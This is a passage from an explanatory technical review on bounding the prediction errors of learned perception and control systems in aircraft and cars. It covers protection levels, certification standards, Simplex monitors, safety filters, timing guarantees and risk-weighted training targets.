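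The formula measures the size of the fault by its effect on the residuals. σ is the standard deviation of the estimated coordinate or angle, and k is the multiplier needed for ordinary Gaussian noise. The formula is approximate because it treats the relationship between the aircraft's position and the image as linear near the estimate.

The case study simulates a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with 1 pixel of noise. It allows an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 and assumes that each keypoint, such as a corner, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty. With four corners and the aircraft 2 km away, the protection level along the runway was over 700 m, because moving forwards changes the image very little from that distance. The sideways and vertical protection levels were between 24 and 52 m. A sideways bound of 24 m is of little use for landing, since the runway extends only 25 m to either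 side of its centre line. Pitch was bounded to within half a degree, but the protection levels for roll and yaw exceeded 4 degrees.

Bruvik and colleagues found two ways to reduce these values. The first is to take the aircraft's orientation from other instruments, so that the camera has to determine only its position. At 2 km, this reduced the protection levels to less than 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. But the calculation treats the orientation as exact. At that distance, a pitch error of 0.1 degrees would shift the estimated height by about 3.5 m.

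The second is to use more keypoints, such as points along the runway's edges. At 1 km from the runway, the protection level along the runway fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and less than 26 m with 30. With many keypoints, the protection level falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. This assumes the errors are independent, which is questionable when one network finds all the points in one image.

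### When several keypoints fail together

If two of the four corners are wrong, the other two provide only four coordinates, too few to determine six unknowns. Some double faults therefore leave no residual, so the four-corner protection levels cover only single faults. Yet the 184 m mistake in the earlier study was a double fault, because misplacing the end of a runway moves two corners. The check happened to detect that one, but the protection level doesn't account for double faults that the check misses.

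If faults were independent, two or more of the four corners would fail together 6 times in 100 million. That is negligible against the case study's budget of 1 in 100,000, but it is more than half of the 1 in 10 million that Yan and colleagues allow for satellites. If corners had even a slight tendency to fail together, the probability would exceed the stricter budget and the protection level would be infinite.

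With five or more keypoints, the method can guard against any two failing together, and the resulting increase in the protection level shrinks as the number of keypoints grows. If the orientation is known, four corners are enough. Neither extra keypoints nor a known orientation helps if haze or an unfamiliar runway displaces all the keypoints consistently.

The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Engineers have years of monitoring data for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues note that no comparable record exists for neural networks that find keypoints. By the rule of three, confirming their figure for one keypoint would take about 30,000 independent images without a fault, which is feasible. Confirming that undetectable combinations occur less than once in ten million approaches would take 30 million approaches without one, and the testing limits described earlier apply here too.

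*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) tested protection levels on recorded drone flights. It used conventional software that recognises features in camera images, where more than a tenth of the matches can be wrong. In one recording, a bound of three standard deviations, which should hold 99.7 percent of the time, contained the vertical error in only 54 percent of images, while the protection level contained it in over 95 percent. In another recording, the protection level contained the error along one horizontal axis in only about 85 percent of images. Li and Waslander attribute this to map errors, which can affect many features at once. Assuming larger measurement noise raised the figure to about 95 percent.

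In these tests, the protection level was far better than the usual bound but still well short of aviation's requirements. A bound can now be calculated for the learned landing system, but the method assumes fault rates and independence for which there is no evidence.

### What regulators require

Aviation rules set a lower maximum probability for failures with worse consequences. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give the limits as one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, one in ten million for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 for major ones. In their illustrative analysis of an aircraft, failing to detect the runway is a major failure with a limit of one in 10,000 per approach, while reporting a wrong latitude is hazardous, with a limit of one in ten million. These limits apply to how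 often a function fails and don't restrict a predictor's average or largest error.

Because testing can't demonstrate the lowest of these probabilities, certification also depends on how engineers develop the software. The current standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires them to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. As Durand and colleagues explain, no one can trace requirements to the millions of parameters that a neural network learns from data.

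The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill this gap. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

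In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks developers to show that a system does its job safely and dependably throughout its declared operating domain. The evidence includes representative data, robustness tests, in-service monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The numerical target therefore remains a failure probability. Durand and colleagues note that EASA considers an estimate of this probability necessary but not sufficient, and also expects evidence of the model's performance.

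The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard, so it covers how developers build and check a system and leaves the permitted failure probability to the safety assessment. The joint committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

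Road-vehicle standards divide the problem differently. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions and, for the most critical functions, targets less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. That target does not cover a neural network that misjudges a distance while its hardware and code work as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases but sets no universal limit on errors. Developers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, often including a statistical target for harmful events, and show that the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for the data, development and testing of AI components, but it also sets no universal limit on their errors.

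None of these road standards requires a worst-case bound on prediction error or a protection level that the car recalculates as it drives. A protection level would also be difficult for a car to calculate, because it has no equivalent of a runway's surveyed corners or a short list of satellites with known fault rates.

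## Can a system be kept safe without a bound on its predictor?

If engineers can't bound a predictor's error, they may still be able to bound the consequences of that error by adding a simpler component that can overrule the predictor. They then try to prove that the system stays safe whatever the predictor does. This proof doesn't require a bound on the predictor's error, but it does require other bounds, such as one on the simpler component's measurement errors.

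### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine but has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that can take over, and a monitor that decides when it should. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while it was running. Aerospace engineers call the approach runtime assurance, and *GURU* (2026) cites its use in flight control and spacecraft.

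*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't need the learned controller's abilities. It only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety. For a car, this may only mean braking within its lane.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. In the car-following example, let v be the follower's speed, a its braking and L the time before its brakes take hold. The car in front has speed u and may brake at up to b. If it brakes as hard as it can, the follower needs a gap of

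vL + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b).

A follower travelling at speed v covers vL during its reaction time L, then v²/(2a) while braking at a. The car in front, travelling at u and braking at b, covers u²/(2b) before it stops. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake at 7.5 m/s², their braking distances are equal, so the gap must cover the distance the follower travels during its reaction time. With 0.1 s until the monitor's next check, 0.1 s of computing and 0.1 s for the brakes to engage, that distance is 9 m. The gap must be at least this long, plus allowances for the learned controller's behaviour and the monitor's errors.

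| Reason for the gap | Distance |
|---|---|
| Reaction time of 0.3 s at 30 m/s | 9.0 m |
| Learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until braking starts | 3.8 m |
| Monitor overstates the front car's speed by 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Monitor overstates the gap by 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Total | 16.0 m |

The monitor must therefore switch to the safe controller when it measures a gap of 16 m. A driver who stays two seconds behind the car in front keeps a gap of 60 m at this speed, so the safe controller would rarely need to act.

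This distance depends on the monitor's errors and the assumption about the other car's brakes, but not on the learned predictor's error, which could be 2 m or 200 m. If the other car can brake at 9 m/s², the follower needs almost 10 m more.

### A monitor with a known detection range

For a stationary obstacle, the same calculation gives a switching distance of 74 m, so the monitor must be able to detect the obstacle from at least that far away. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, start instead from the distance at which detection is certain. If D is the distance available for stopping, the highest safe speed is

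v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Their monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and a geometric rule instead of a neural network. The rule marks an obstacle wherever the measured surface suddenly becomes steeper. Because the rule is simple, they can prove how tall an obstacle must be for the monitor to detect it at a given distance. In their simulated example, the safe speed is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), so the guarantee would not cover a car travelling at 30 m/s. The safe speed implies a detection range of about 21 m for the rear of a car, although the lidar reaches 100 m.

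Bansal and colleagues tested the rule on 16 scenes from Waymo's public recordings, containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the rule splitting one vehicle in two. This is good evidence that the rule works in clear weather, but many labels show the same vehicle in successive scans, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

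They also state that the monitor needs a strict bound on how far it can overestimate a distance. Their test allowed an overestimate of 10 cm plus 5 percent of the distance, or about 1.2 m at 21 m, but the safe-speed calculation allows for only 10 cm. The calculation also allows only 10 ms for computing, although they cite a running time of 40 ms on an embedded computer. Using the larger figures for both lowers the safe speed only slightly, to 17.0 m/s.

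Weather matters much more. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The safe speed would then be about 12 m/s in haze and less than 4 m/s in dense fog, and the car would need an up-to-date measure of its lidar's range. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A monitor can't protect against a perception failure that it shares with the learned controller. If both rely on a camera and glare hides the car in front, the monitor won't detect the car either, so it won't switch away from the learned controller. Running two copies of the same software doesn't help, because they contain the same faults. *GURU* describes design diversity, meaning components that work in different ways, as the established defence in nuclear power. But diversity doesn't guarantee that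 components fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example of separately written programs that failed together.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses which learned outputs a monitor may safely use. It represents the car's software as a network of functions through which faults can spread. Suppose the obstacle detector uses images from a preprocessing stage. If the monitor doesn't use that stage, a fault there can't cause an unsafe action in the paper's model, because the monitor still finds the obstacle. If the monitor does use it, the same fault can corrupt both components, and the paper proves that the guarantee no longer holds.

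Bansal and colleagues' monitor does use the learned system's lane markings, to avoid stopping for obstacles in other lanes. They justify this by noting that lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's outputs. But both use the same camera and lidar data, so bad weather could make them fail together. Bansal and colleagues accept that the guarantee doesn't cover that case, and compare the assumption that lane detection works to the usual assumption that the brakes work.

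The design was tested in a driving simulator with the learned system made to ignore an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the learned system alone and in none with either the old or the new monitor. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane and posed no danger, the car still stopped in nine of ten runs with the old monitor, but in only three of ten with the new one, which uses lane information.

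Unnecessary stops are a serious problem because perception failures are common. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) argues that a car can't stop for every failure it detects. Its monitor builds alternative versions of the scene and checks whether the planned path would be much riskier in them. For example, if the radar detects an obstacle that the camera software missed, the monitor adds it to the scene. On 100 simulated failures, the method scored twice as high as the best competing method on a measure that combines missed and false alarms. However, the alternative versions are certain to include the real scene only if at least one part of the perception system is right.

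### Predictive safety filters

A Simplex monitor replaces the learned controller completely, whereas a safety filter changes its commands as little as possible. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter, which always keeps a plan for reaching safety. At every time step, it works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
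2. The filter looks for a plan that obeys all safety limits for the next N steps and ends in a known safe set of states, such as standstill for a car. The plan's opening command must be as close as possible to the proposed one.
3. If such a plan exists, the machine carries out its opening command. The rest of the plan becomes the backup.
4. If no such plan exists, the filter falls back on the remaining steps of its last plan, adjusting them if necessary.
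5. If those steps run out, the machine has reached the safe set, where a simple controller keeps it.

If the filter's model is exact and a plan exists at the start, the machine is always either following a safe plan or already in the safe set. If the model is inexact, the filter tightens the limits for later steps, much like the tubes described earlier. The proof then requires a bound on the model's error that holds at every future step with the desired probability. The filter also needs the machine's current state.

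In a simulation, a learning algorithm with the filter swung a pendulum up to 180 degrees without ever passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, whereas the same algorithm without the filter broke the limits. The simulation used the model's own predicted standard deviation to represent its error, but one standard deviation is too small for the high-probability bound that the theorem requires.

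### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a safety filter a simpler test. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then accepts only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance to a wall and γ is 0.5 per second. A robot may then approach the wall at up to 5 m/s from 10 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. As h can shrink no faster than exponentially, it never becomes negative.

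The filter needs to know h, which it usually has to estimate. If the estimated distance may be wrong by up to ε, the robot can stay safe by subtracting ε from it. With an ε of 0.4 m and an estimated distance of 1 m, the permitted speed falls from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s. For more complicated machines, an error in the state also changes the predicted effect of each command. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives a version for this case, which requires

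predicted rate of change of h − (A + B × size of the command) ≥ −γh,

with all quantities calculated at the estimated state. A and B are proportional to ε and to how quickly the machine's behaviour changes from one state to another.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested this version on a modified Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. They drove it forwards at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its starting point. The Segway estimated its position with a camera, and they assumed an error of at most 0.4 m, based on comparisons with a motion-capture system. With an ordinary barrier function, the Segway crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed within it. With the robust version, both the estimated and true positions stayed within the limit.

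The experiment shows that allowing for measurement error can prevent a real violation, but also that a safety filter still needs a bound on perception error. The filter can correct any command from a learned controller, but it relies on the estimate of the Segway's position being accurate to within 0.4 m. That bound came from measured errors, so a later error could exceed it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) found that robust barrier functions kept a simulated system safe only up to a critical level of error. The dangerous errors made the system seem further inside the safe set than it was.

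### Machines that can't simply stop

A Segway also has no passive safe state, because it falls over if its motors switch off. To brake, it must first roll forwards slightly so that its body leans back. Cosner and colleagues therefore used a balancing controller as the backup. Their filter accepts a command only if, within the next second, this controller could bring the Segway into a region where it can keep balancing without crossing the limit.

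The backup has to keep measuring the Segway's tilt, so it also fails if the tilt sensors do. Similarly, an aeroplane's backup needs reliable speed and attitude measurements to keep the aeroplane flying. Even a car isn't always safe after stopping, for example in the fast lane of a motorway.

Each of these methods removes the need for one bound but requires others.

| Method | Needs no limit on | Must limit |
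|---|---|---|
| Simplex for the following car | Errors of the learned predictor | Monitor's errors, both cars' braking, reaction time |
| Lidar monitor in Perception Simplex | Obstacles missed by the learned detector | Lidar's detection range and distance error, obstacle movement, computing time |
| Predictive safety filter | Commands from the learned controller | Error of the filter's model at every step |
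| Measurement-robust barrier function | Commands from the learned controller | Error in the estimated state, how quickly the machine's behaviour changes |

Replacing one bound with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier to justify. Engineers can measure a car's brakes and analyse a geometric lidar rule, but no one can measure or analyse how a large neural network behaves on every possible street. However, if a safety filter gets the car's position from the learned predictor, it still needs a bound on that predictor.

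A controller can instead learn how the machine behaves while operating it. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on the total number of times such a controller violates its requirements, which is not enough where one violation can kill someone. The method requires a known range for the model's unknown parameters and a bound on the disturbances. The paper's limit on the machine's largest deviation grows exponentially with the size of that parameter range.

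### Late predictions

All these methods also need their results on time. At 30 m/s, a delay of 100 ms makes the measured distance to a stationary obstacle 3 m too long, which is 2.5 times the 1.2 m margin in the car-following example.

Delays can also make a feedback loop fail abruptly. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delays to learned driving systems. The systems completed at least 91 percent of routes with up to 100 ms of delay, but at most about 8 percent with 200 ms, where they collided in 83 to 100 percent of runs. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), an ordinary barrier function kept a simulated Segway within its limits at 40 updates a second, but not at 20 or with a 30 ms delay in its commands.

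To check whether a program will always meet its deadline, engineers use its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware for any permitted input. The average isn't enough, since a program that usually takes 30 ms may occasionally take 300 ms. The longest time measured in a test isn't a bound either, because an untested case may take longer, just as it may produce a larger prediction error.

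If a program does the same amount of computation for every input and nothing can interrupt it, engineers can calculate its worst-case execution time by dividing the number of clock cycles it needs by the clock speed. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) does this for two steps of a vision system that maps the space around a car. The steps run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. One step needs about 930,000 cycles at 200 million cycles a second, or 4.7 ms.

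In practice, that step usually took 52.5 ms because the chip also had to fetch data from memory, and up to 88.7 ms when other programs were using the memory heavily. The calculated bounds for the two steps total 11.6 ms, which is less than 1 percent of the about 1.3 seconds the whole vision system takes per set of images.

### The slowest inferences

On ordinary hardware, the same network can take very different times to process the same image. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) measured an average of 1.2 ms for one network, but the slowest of 500 runs took 3.9 ms. When another program put a light load on the memory, the average rose only to 1.5 ms, while the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.8 ms.

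Que and colleagues ran an image-recognition network 100,000 times on each of several processors, always with the same input. The slowest run on their FPGA took about 1.4 times as long as the median. The ratio reached 4.4 on a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, and 23.6 on an NVIDIA L4 data-centre processor. The L4 was in a shared cluster, so its result may not be typical of a car. A high ratio matters less on a fast processor, whose slowest run may still meet the deadline.

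Running time can also vary with the input, because some networks do more work for some scenes than others. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) found that running several networks together made the delay before their combined result much more variable. Networks that reason in text before acting can be far too slow even on average. *FactorDrive* (2026), a driving system of this kind, takes 3.46 seconds per decision on a powerful NVIDIA H100 processor. A car at 30 m/s would travel 104 m in that time.

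Part of the variation comes from the CPU that starts each calculation on the GPU, because its operating system may be busy with other work. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) let the GPU run the loop by itself. This reduced the variation in processing time from 1.70 to 0.01 ms in a system that connects a camera to a display. The variation in the total time from camera to display fell proportionally less, from 4.83 to 0.66 ms.

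Benchmarks have started to measure slow runs as well as averages. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) scores safety-critical tasks by the time within which 99.9 percent of runs finish. At ten images a second, a run would exceed that time once every 100 seconds on average. The benchmark uses this level partly because measuring rarer delays would make the tests too long.

### Tolerating missed deadlines

Que and colleagues also tested a 100 ms deadline, using six image-recognition runs as a stand-in for the full vision system. The median time was 95.5 ms, and 0.07 percent of results were late, the slowest by 69 ms. At ten results a second, about 25 deadlines would be missed every hour. In a test that started straight after other work on the same computer, the share of late results was almost ten times as high.

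They then added a watchdog, a program that issues the previous result if the new one is late. It shifts the old result to allow for the car's movement and marks it as out of date. In 300,000 runs, an output was always available within 10.2 ms of the deadline. Reusing the old result turns a missed deadline into a prediction error, because the old result does not include a pedestrian who has just stepped into view.

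Whether a machine can tolerate missed deadlines depends on how many it misses in a row. *REPOSE* (2026) describes *weakly hard* real-time systems, which may miss at most m deadlines in any k consecutive runs. A hard real-time system is the special case in which m is zero. An average miss rate doesn't limit consecutive misses. If all 25 of the hour's missed deadlines came in a row, a car at 30 m/s would travel 75 m without a new result.

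The permitted number of misses depends on how quickly the machine's deviation grows without new information. In Dean and Recht's unstable example, a deviation of 1 m grows to 1.21 m after two missed corrections and 2.6 m after ten. For the following car, suppose the monitor may miss two checks in any ten. In the worst case the two misses are consecutive, which adds 0.2 s to the reaction time and raises the switching distance from 16 m to about 25 m.

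Software can enforce the limit by counting late results and handing control to the safe controller before the count gets too high. The counter and the safe controller must never be late themselves. This is easier to guarantee if they run on a separate processor and do the same small amount of work at every step.

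## What does worst-case design cost, and when is an average the better target?

Each worst-case allowance makes cars follow at a greater distance, so a road can carry fewer of them. At 30 m/s, with cars 5 m long and two-second gaps of 60 m, a lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour. The table shows how this number falls if every car adds one of the margins calculated earlier.

| Added margin | Basis for the margin | Cars per hour |
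|---|---|---|
| None | Exact predictions | 1,660 |
| 1.2 m | Gaussian errors, 1 in a billion | 1,630 |
| 15 m | Student-t errors, 1 in a million | 1,350 |
| 150 m | Student-t errors, 1 in a billion | 500 |
| 6.3 km | Variance alone, 1 in a billion | 17 |

The smallest margin has almost no downside, but the largest would make the cars useless, and their passengers would travel another way, which might be more dangerous.

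### When no path is safe enough

A margin can also stop a machine. A robot 0.5 m wide can pass between two people standing 2 m apart only if the margin around each person is at most 0.75 m. If the margin grows by half a metre for every second the planner looks ahead, to allow for people moving, the planner will treat any such gap more than 1.5 seconds away as closed. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem: once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Better predictions may not help, because a dense crowd may have no free path until people make way.

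In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated a robot crossing a crowded area of 3 m by 3 m. They compared a learned controller with ORCA, a geometric method that picks velocities to avoid collisions, on the assumption that others will also do part of the avoiding. ORCA received everyone's exact position and velocity. With 11 pedestrians, each method reached the goal without a collision in about 95 percent of runs. With 21, more than the learned controller was trained with, it succeeded in 86 percent of runs and ORCA in 75 percent. The robot also stood still more often under ORCA as the crowd grew.

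This only partly supports the case against rigid safety rules, because at the highest density the learned controller touched someone in about one run in eight. Two older learned methods succeeded in at most 12 percent of runs, so learning alone is not enough.

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the planner treats the margins as soft limits. It can violate them with a penalty, so it always finds some path. Before the robot moves, a separate check tests this path and a contingency manoeuvre against the full margins. The margins adapt to maintain a target rate of coverage, averaged over the long run.

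A vehicle that stops on a road also affects other people. In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Even so, stopping may well have been safer than driving on.

A planner can also have fewer collisions in tests simply because it drives more slowly. *OnCue* (2026) reduced a driving planner's collisions by training it on simulated hazards, but slowing a planner without this training until it covered the same distance as the trained one achieved 57 percent of the reduction. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing the planner's reward for progress lowered collisions, even per kilometre, but the cars covered much less ground. The planner's geometric check for overlapping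 vehicles made the cars safer without slowing them down, since removing it raised collisions per kilometre by 70 percent and hardly changed the distance driven.

### Worst cases that may never occur

A bound must cover every combination of events that its assumptions permit, however unlikely. Kaul and colleagues used two tests to decide which missed objects could lead to a collision. The cautious test allows each vehicle any movement within set limits on acceleration. It flagged 98 percent of the missed objects, and a car that braked for everything it flagged would hardly move. The other test follows a single predicted path for each vehicle and flagged 2 percent. It can overlook a collision that begins with an unexpected manoeuvre, so the true share of dangerous misses is uncertain.

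Even the cautious test did not assume a true worst case. Kaul and colleagues limited braking to 3 m/s², a value typical of ordinary driving, because with limits near what cars can physically do, the test would have flagged nearly every object.

Bounds also discard information about how likely each error is. Suppose the car-following predictor errs by exactly 1.2 m at every step. A worst-case design must allow for the 1.2 m deviation that results if all the errors have the same sign. If the sign is random and independent at each step, the gap's standard deviation is only 28 cm. In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) object to bounded-disturbance methods because these methods use only the range of possible disturbances and ignore their probabilities. The objection is sound where engineers know the probabilities, but for learned predictors they often don't. The recordings described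 earlier also show that errors tend to persist, which makes the worst case more likely than it would be if errors were independent.

The National Academies also warn that a single model trained to cope with every possible change in conditions may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. They suggest combining robustness with adaptation during operation, for example by switching between several models.

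### Smooth harm and threshold harm

Whether to minimize the average or the maximum error depends on how harm grows with error. Suppose a car must stop for an obstacle and decides when to brake from one prediction of the distance. If it overestimates the distance by d and keeps no margin, it brakes d too late and hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2ad), where a is its deceleration. At 7.5 m/s², an error of 10 cm leads to an impact at 1.2 m/s, and an error of 2 m leads to one at 5.5 m/s. The energy of the impact is proportional to d, so harm increases smoothly with error. If the car instead keeps a margin of 1.2 m, only errors larger than that cause a collision.

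Suppose two predictors are each equally likely to err in either direction. The precise one is off by 0.1 m in 999 of 1,000 predictions and by 2 m in the remaining one. The steady one is always off by 0.3 m.

| | Precise predictor | Steady predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.12 m | 0.30 m |
| Largest error | 2 m | 0.3 m |
| No margin: average impact energy per kilogram | 0.4 J | 1.1 J |
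| Margin of 1.2 m: collisions per million stops | 500 | 0 |

The precise predictor does about a third as much harm as the steady one when there is no margin, but it causes all the collisions when the margin is added. The steady predictor is better only for margins between about 0.3 and 2 m. Below that range, the steady predictor's ordinary errors cause a collision in half of all stops. Above it, neither predictor causes collisions, and the precise one gives a smoother ride.

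A real car predicts the distance repeatedly as it approaches. This favours the precise predictor if its large errors are isolated, because the next prediction corrects them, but it doesn't help if fog makes the errors persist.

The moral argument for averages concerns total harm across a population. Suppose a fleet that covers a billion miles a year could halve the human rate of around two crashes per million miles, using software whose errors nobody can bound. Deploying it would prevent about 1,000 crashes a year, and those crashes would still happen in each year spent waiting for a proof. If the software is that good, 10 to 20 million miles of driving would be enough to show that it crashes less often than people do, which is far easier than showing that it fails no more than once in a billion hours.

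This is a strong argument, but it relies on the average *harm*, not the average squared error. The two can rank predictors differently, as the table shows. A short test can also miss much of the average harm if most of it comes from rare disasters, such as a fault that makes thousands of cars fail on the same day.

### Targets between the average and the maximum

Several training targets give large errors more weight than an average does, without depending entirely on the single largest. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes. If X is the size of the error and q is the fraction of outcomes that count as the worst,

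CVaR_q = the smallest value, over all c, of c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/q.

The best c is the level that errors exceed with probability q, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst errors exceed c. Developers can train with this formula by adjusting c along with the network's parameters. If q is 1, CVaR is the mean error, and as q approaches zero it approaches the maximum error.

The precise predictor's worst 1 percent of errors average 0.29 m, slightly less than the steady predictor's 0.3 m, but its worst 0.1 percent average 2 m. The steady predictor becomes preferable when q falls below about 0.95 percent, so the ranking depends on the choice of q.

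CVaR can also distinguish distributions that have the same variance. When both have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the worst 0.1 percent of errors average 0.71 m for the Gaussian and 2.2 m for the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A limit on CVaR implies a one-step promise at the same level and, unlike that promise, also limits the average size of the exceedances. But an hour of driving yields only 36 errors in the worst 0.1 percent, and none when q is one in a million.

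Training on the maximum loss means choosing the network's parameters θ to achieve

min over θ of max over i of |eᵢ(θ)|,

where i runs over the training examples. One mislabelled example can then determine the result. A softer version minimises the average of |e|ᵖ, with p larger than the usual 2. The precise predictor has the smaller average for p = 2 and p = 3, and the steady one for p = 4.

Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the average but lets the conditions vary:

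min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss].

Here U is the set of probability distributions that the designers want to guard against, and E_Q is the average under one of them. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01 square metres in clear weather and 1 square metre in fog, and fog makes up 1 percent of the test data. The ordinary average is 0.02. The worst average is 0.11 if fog could make up as much as 10 percent of future driving, and 1 if it could make up all of it. The National Academies propose public test sets that apply a similar idea, in which developers would have to keep risk, meaning harm times probability, below a tolerance across a range of scenario frequencies.

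CVaR is the special case in which U contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q at 1 percent, it allows for fog becoming up to a hundred times as common. It can't allow for situations missing from the data, because multiplying a frequency of zero still gives zero.

Other sets do include new situations. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Gahlawat and colleagues design a controller that keeps the distribution of a machine's true state within a stated Wasserstein distance of the distribution its model predicts.

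A small distance still allows rare large errors. Moving the steady predictor's errors by an average of 1 cm raises its mean error by at most 1 cm, but it can also push 1.1 percent of the errors from 0.3 m to the 1.2 m margin, which is 400 an hour. A robust guarantee on a smooth average therefore does little to limit how often errors reach a threshold.

### Weighting errors by their effect on safety

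The targets so far depend on the size of the error. A predictor's errors also matter more in some situations than in others, and often more in one direction. For example, overestimating the gap ahead matters more than underestimating it.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, built this into training. They define a risk function ρ(s, ε), which gives the expected future harm from making the error ε in state s, or the CVaR of that harm for a more cautious design. To calculate it, they simulate the whole feedback loop with an assumed model of later errors. The training loss becomes

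ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, ε),

where λ sets the importance of risk. They also collect more training data in states where

w(s) = (largest ρ(s, ε) over all errors ε) − ρ(s, 0)

is large. This is the harm that an error can add. It is small if a crash will happen whatever the predictor does, and largest if there is just enough time to avoid one.

In a test on balancing a pendulum from camera images, the new loss raised the average time before a failure from 234 steps to 492 out of a possible 500. The main test simulated a camera system that detects other aircraft, using 1,000 encounters in which two aircraft would come within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically if neither reacted. The new loss alone helped only slightly. Collecting data where errors matter most cut near-collisions by 33 percent, and both changes together cut them by 37 percent, so most of the benefit came from choosing better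 examples rather than from the loss.

Later work has extended the idea from training to operation. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, let a car's planner decide where its detector should look closely:

1. The detector scans the whole image at low resolution, and the planner picks an action.
2. The software inserts an imaginary object at one place after another and notes where it would change that action.
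3. The detector examines those places at high resolution, along with the detected objects on which the action depends.
4. If the action changes, the process repeats.

On three sets of recordings, this method gave the same action as a high-resolution scan of the whole image in about 98 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the actions always match for certain planners if the detector finds the same objects in part of an image as in the whole. Real detectors meet this condition only approximately, and the action based on the full high-resolution scan may itself be wrong.

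In a driving simulator, the method led to 3.1 unnecessary hard brakings per run, compared with 4.0 for the full scan. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4 percent of runs (about two) with the method and 1.1 percent (about five) with the full scan. These counts are too small to show a real difference, but there is no sign that looking selectively made the car less safe.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) trained predictors of vehicle movement in a closed loop, so that each new prediction started from the results of earlier ones. On the ordinary accuracy test, a single six-second prediction, these predictors did about as well as conventionally trained ones. But when they updated their predictions as often as possible, they had 17 to 35 percent fewer collisions on three datasets.

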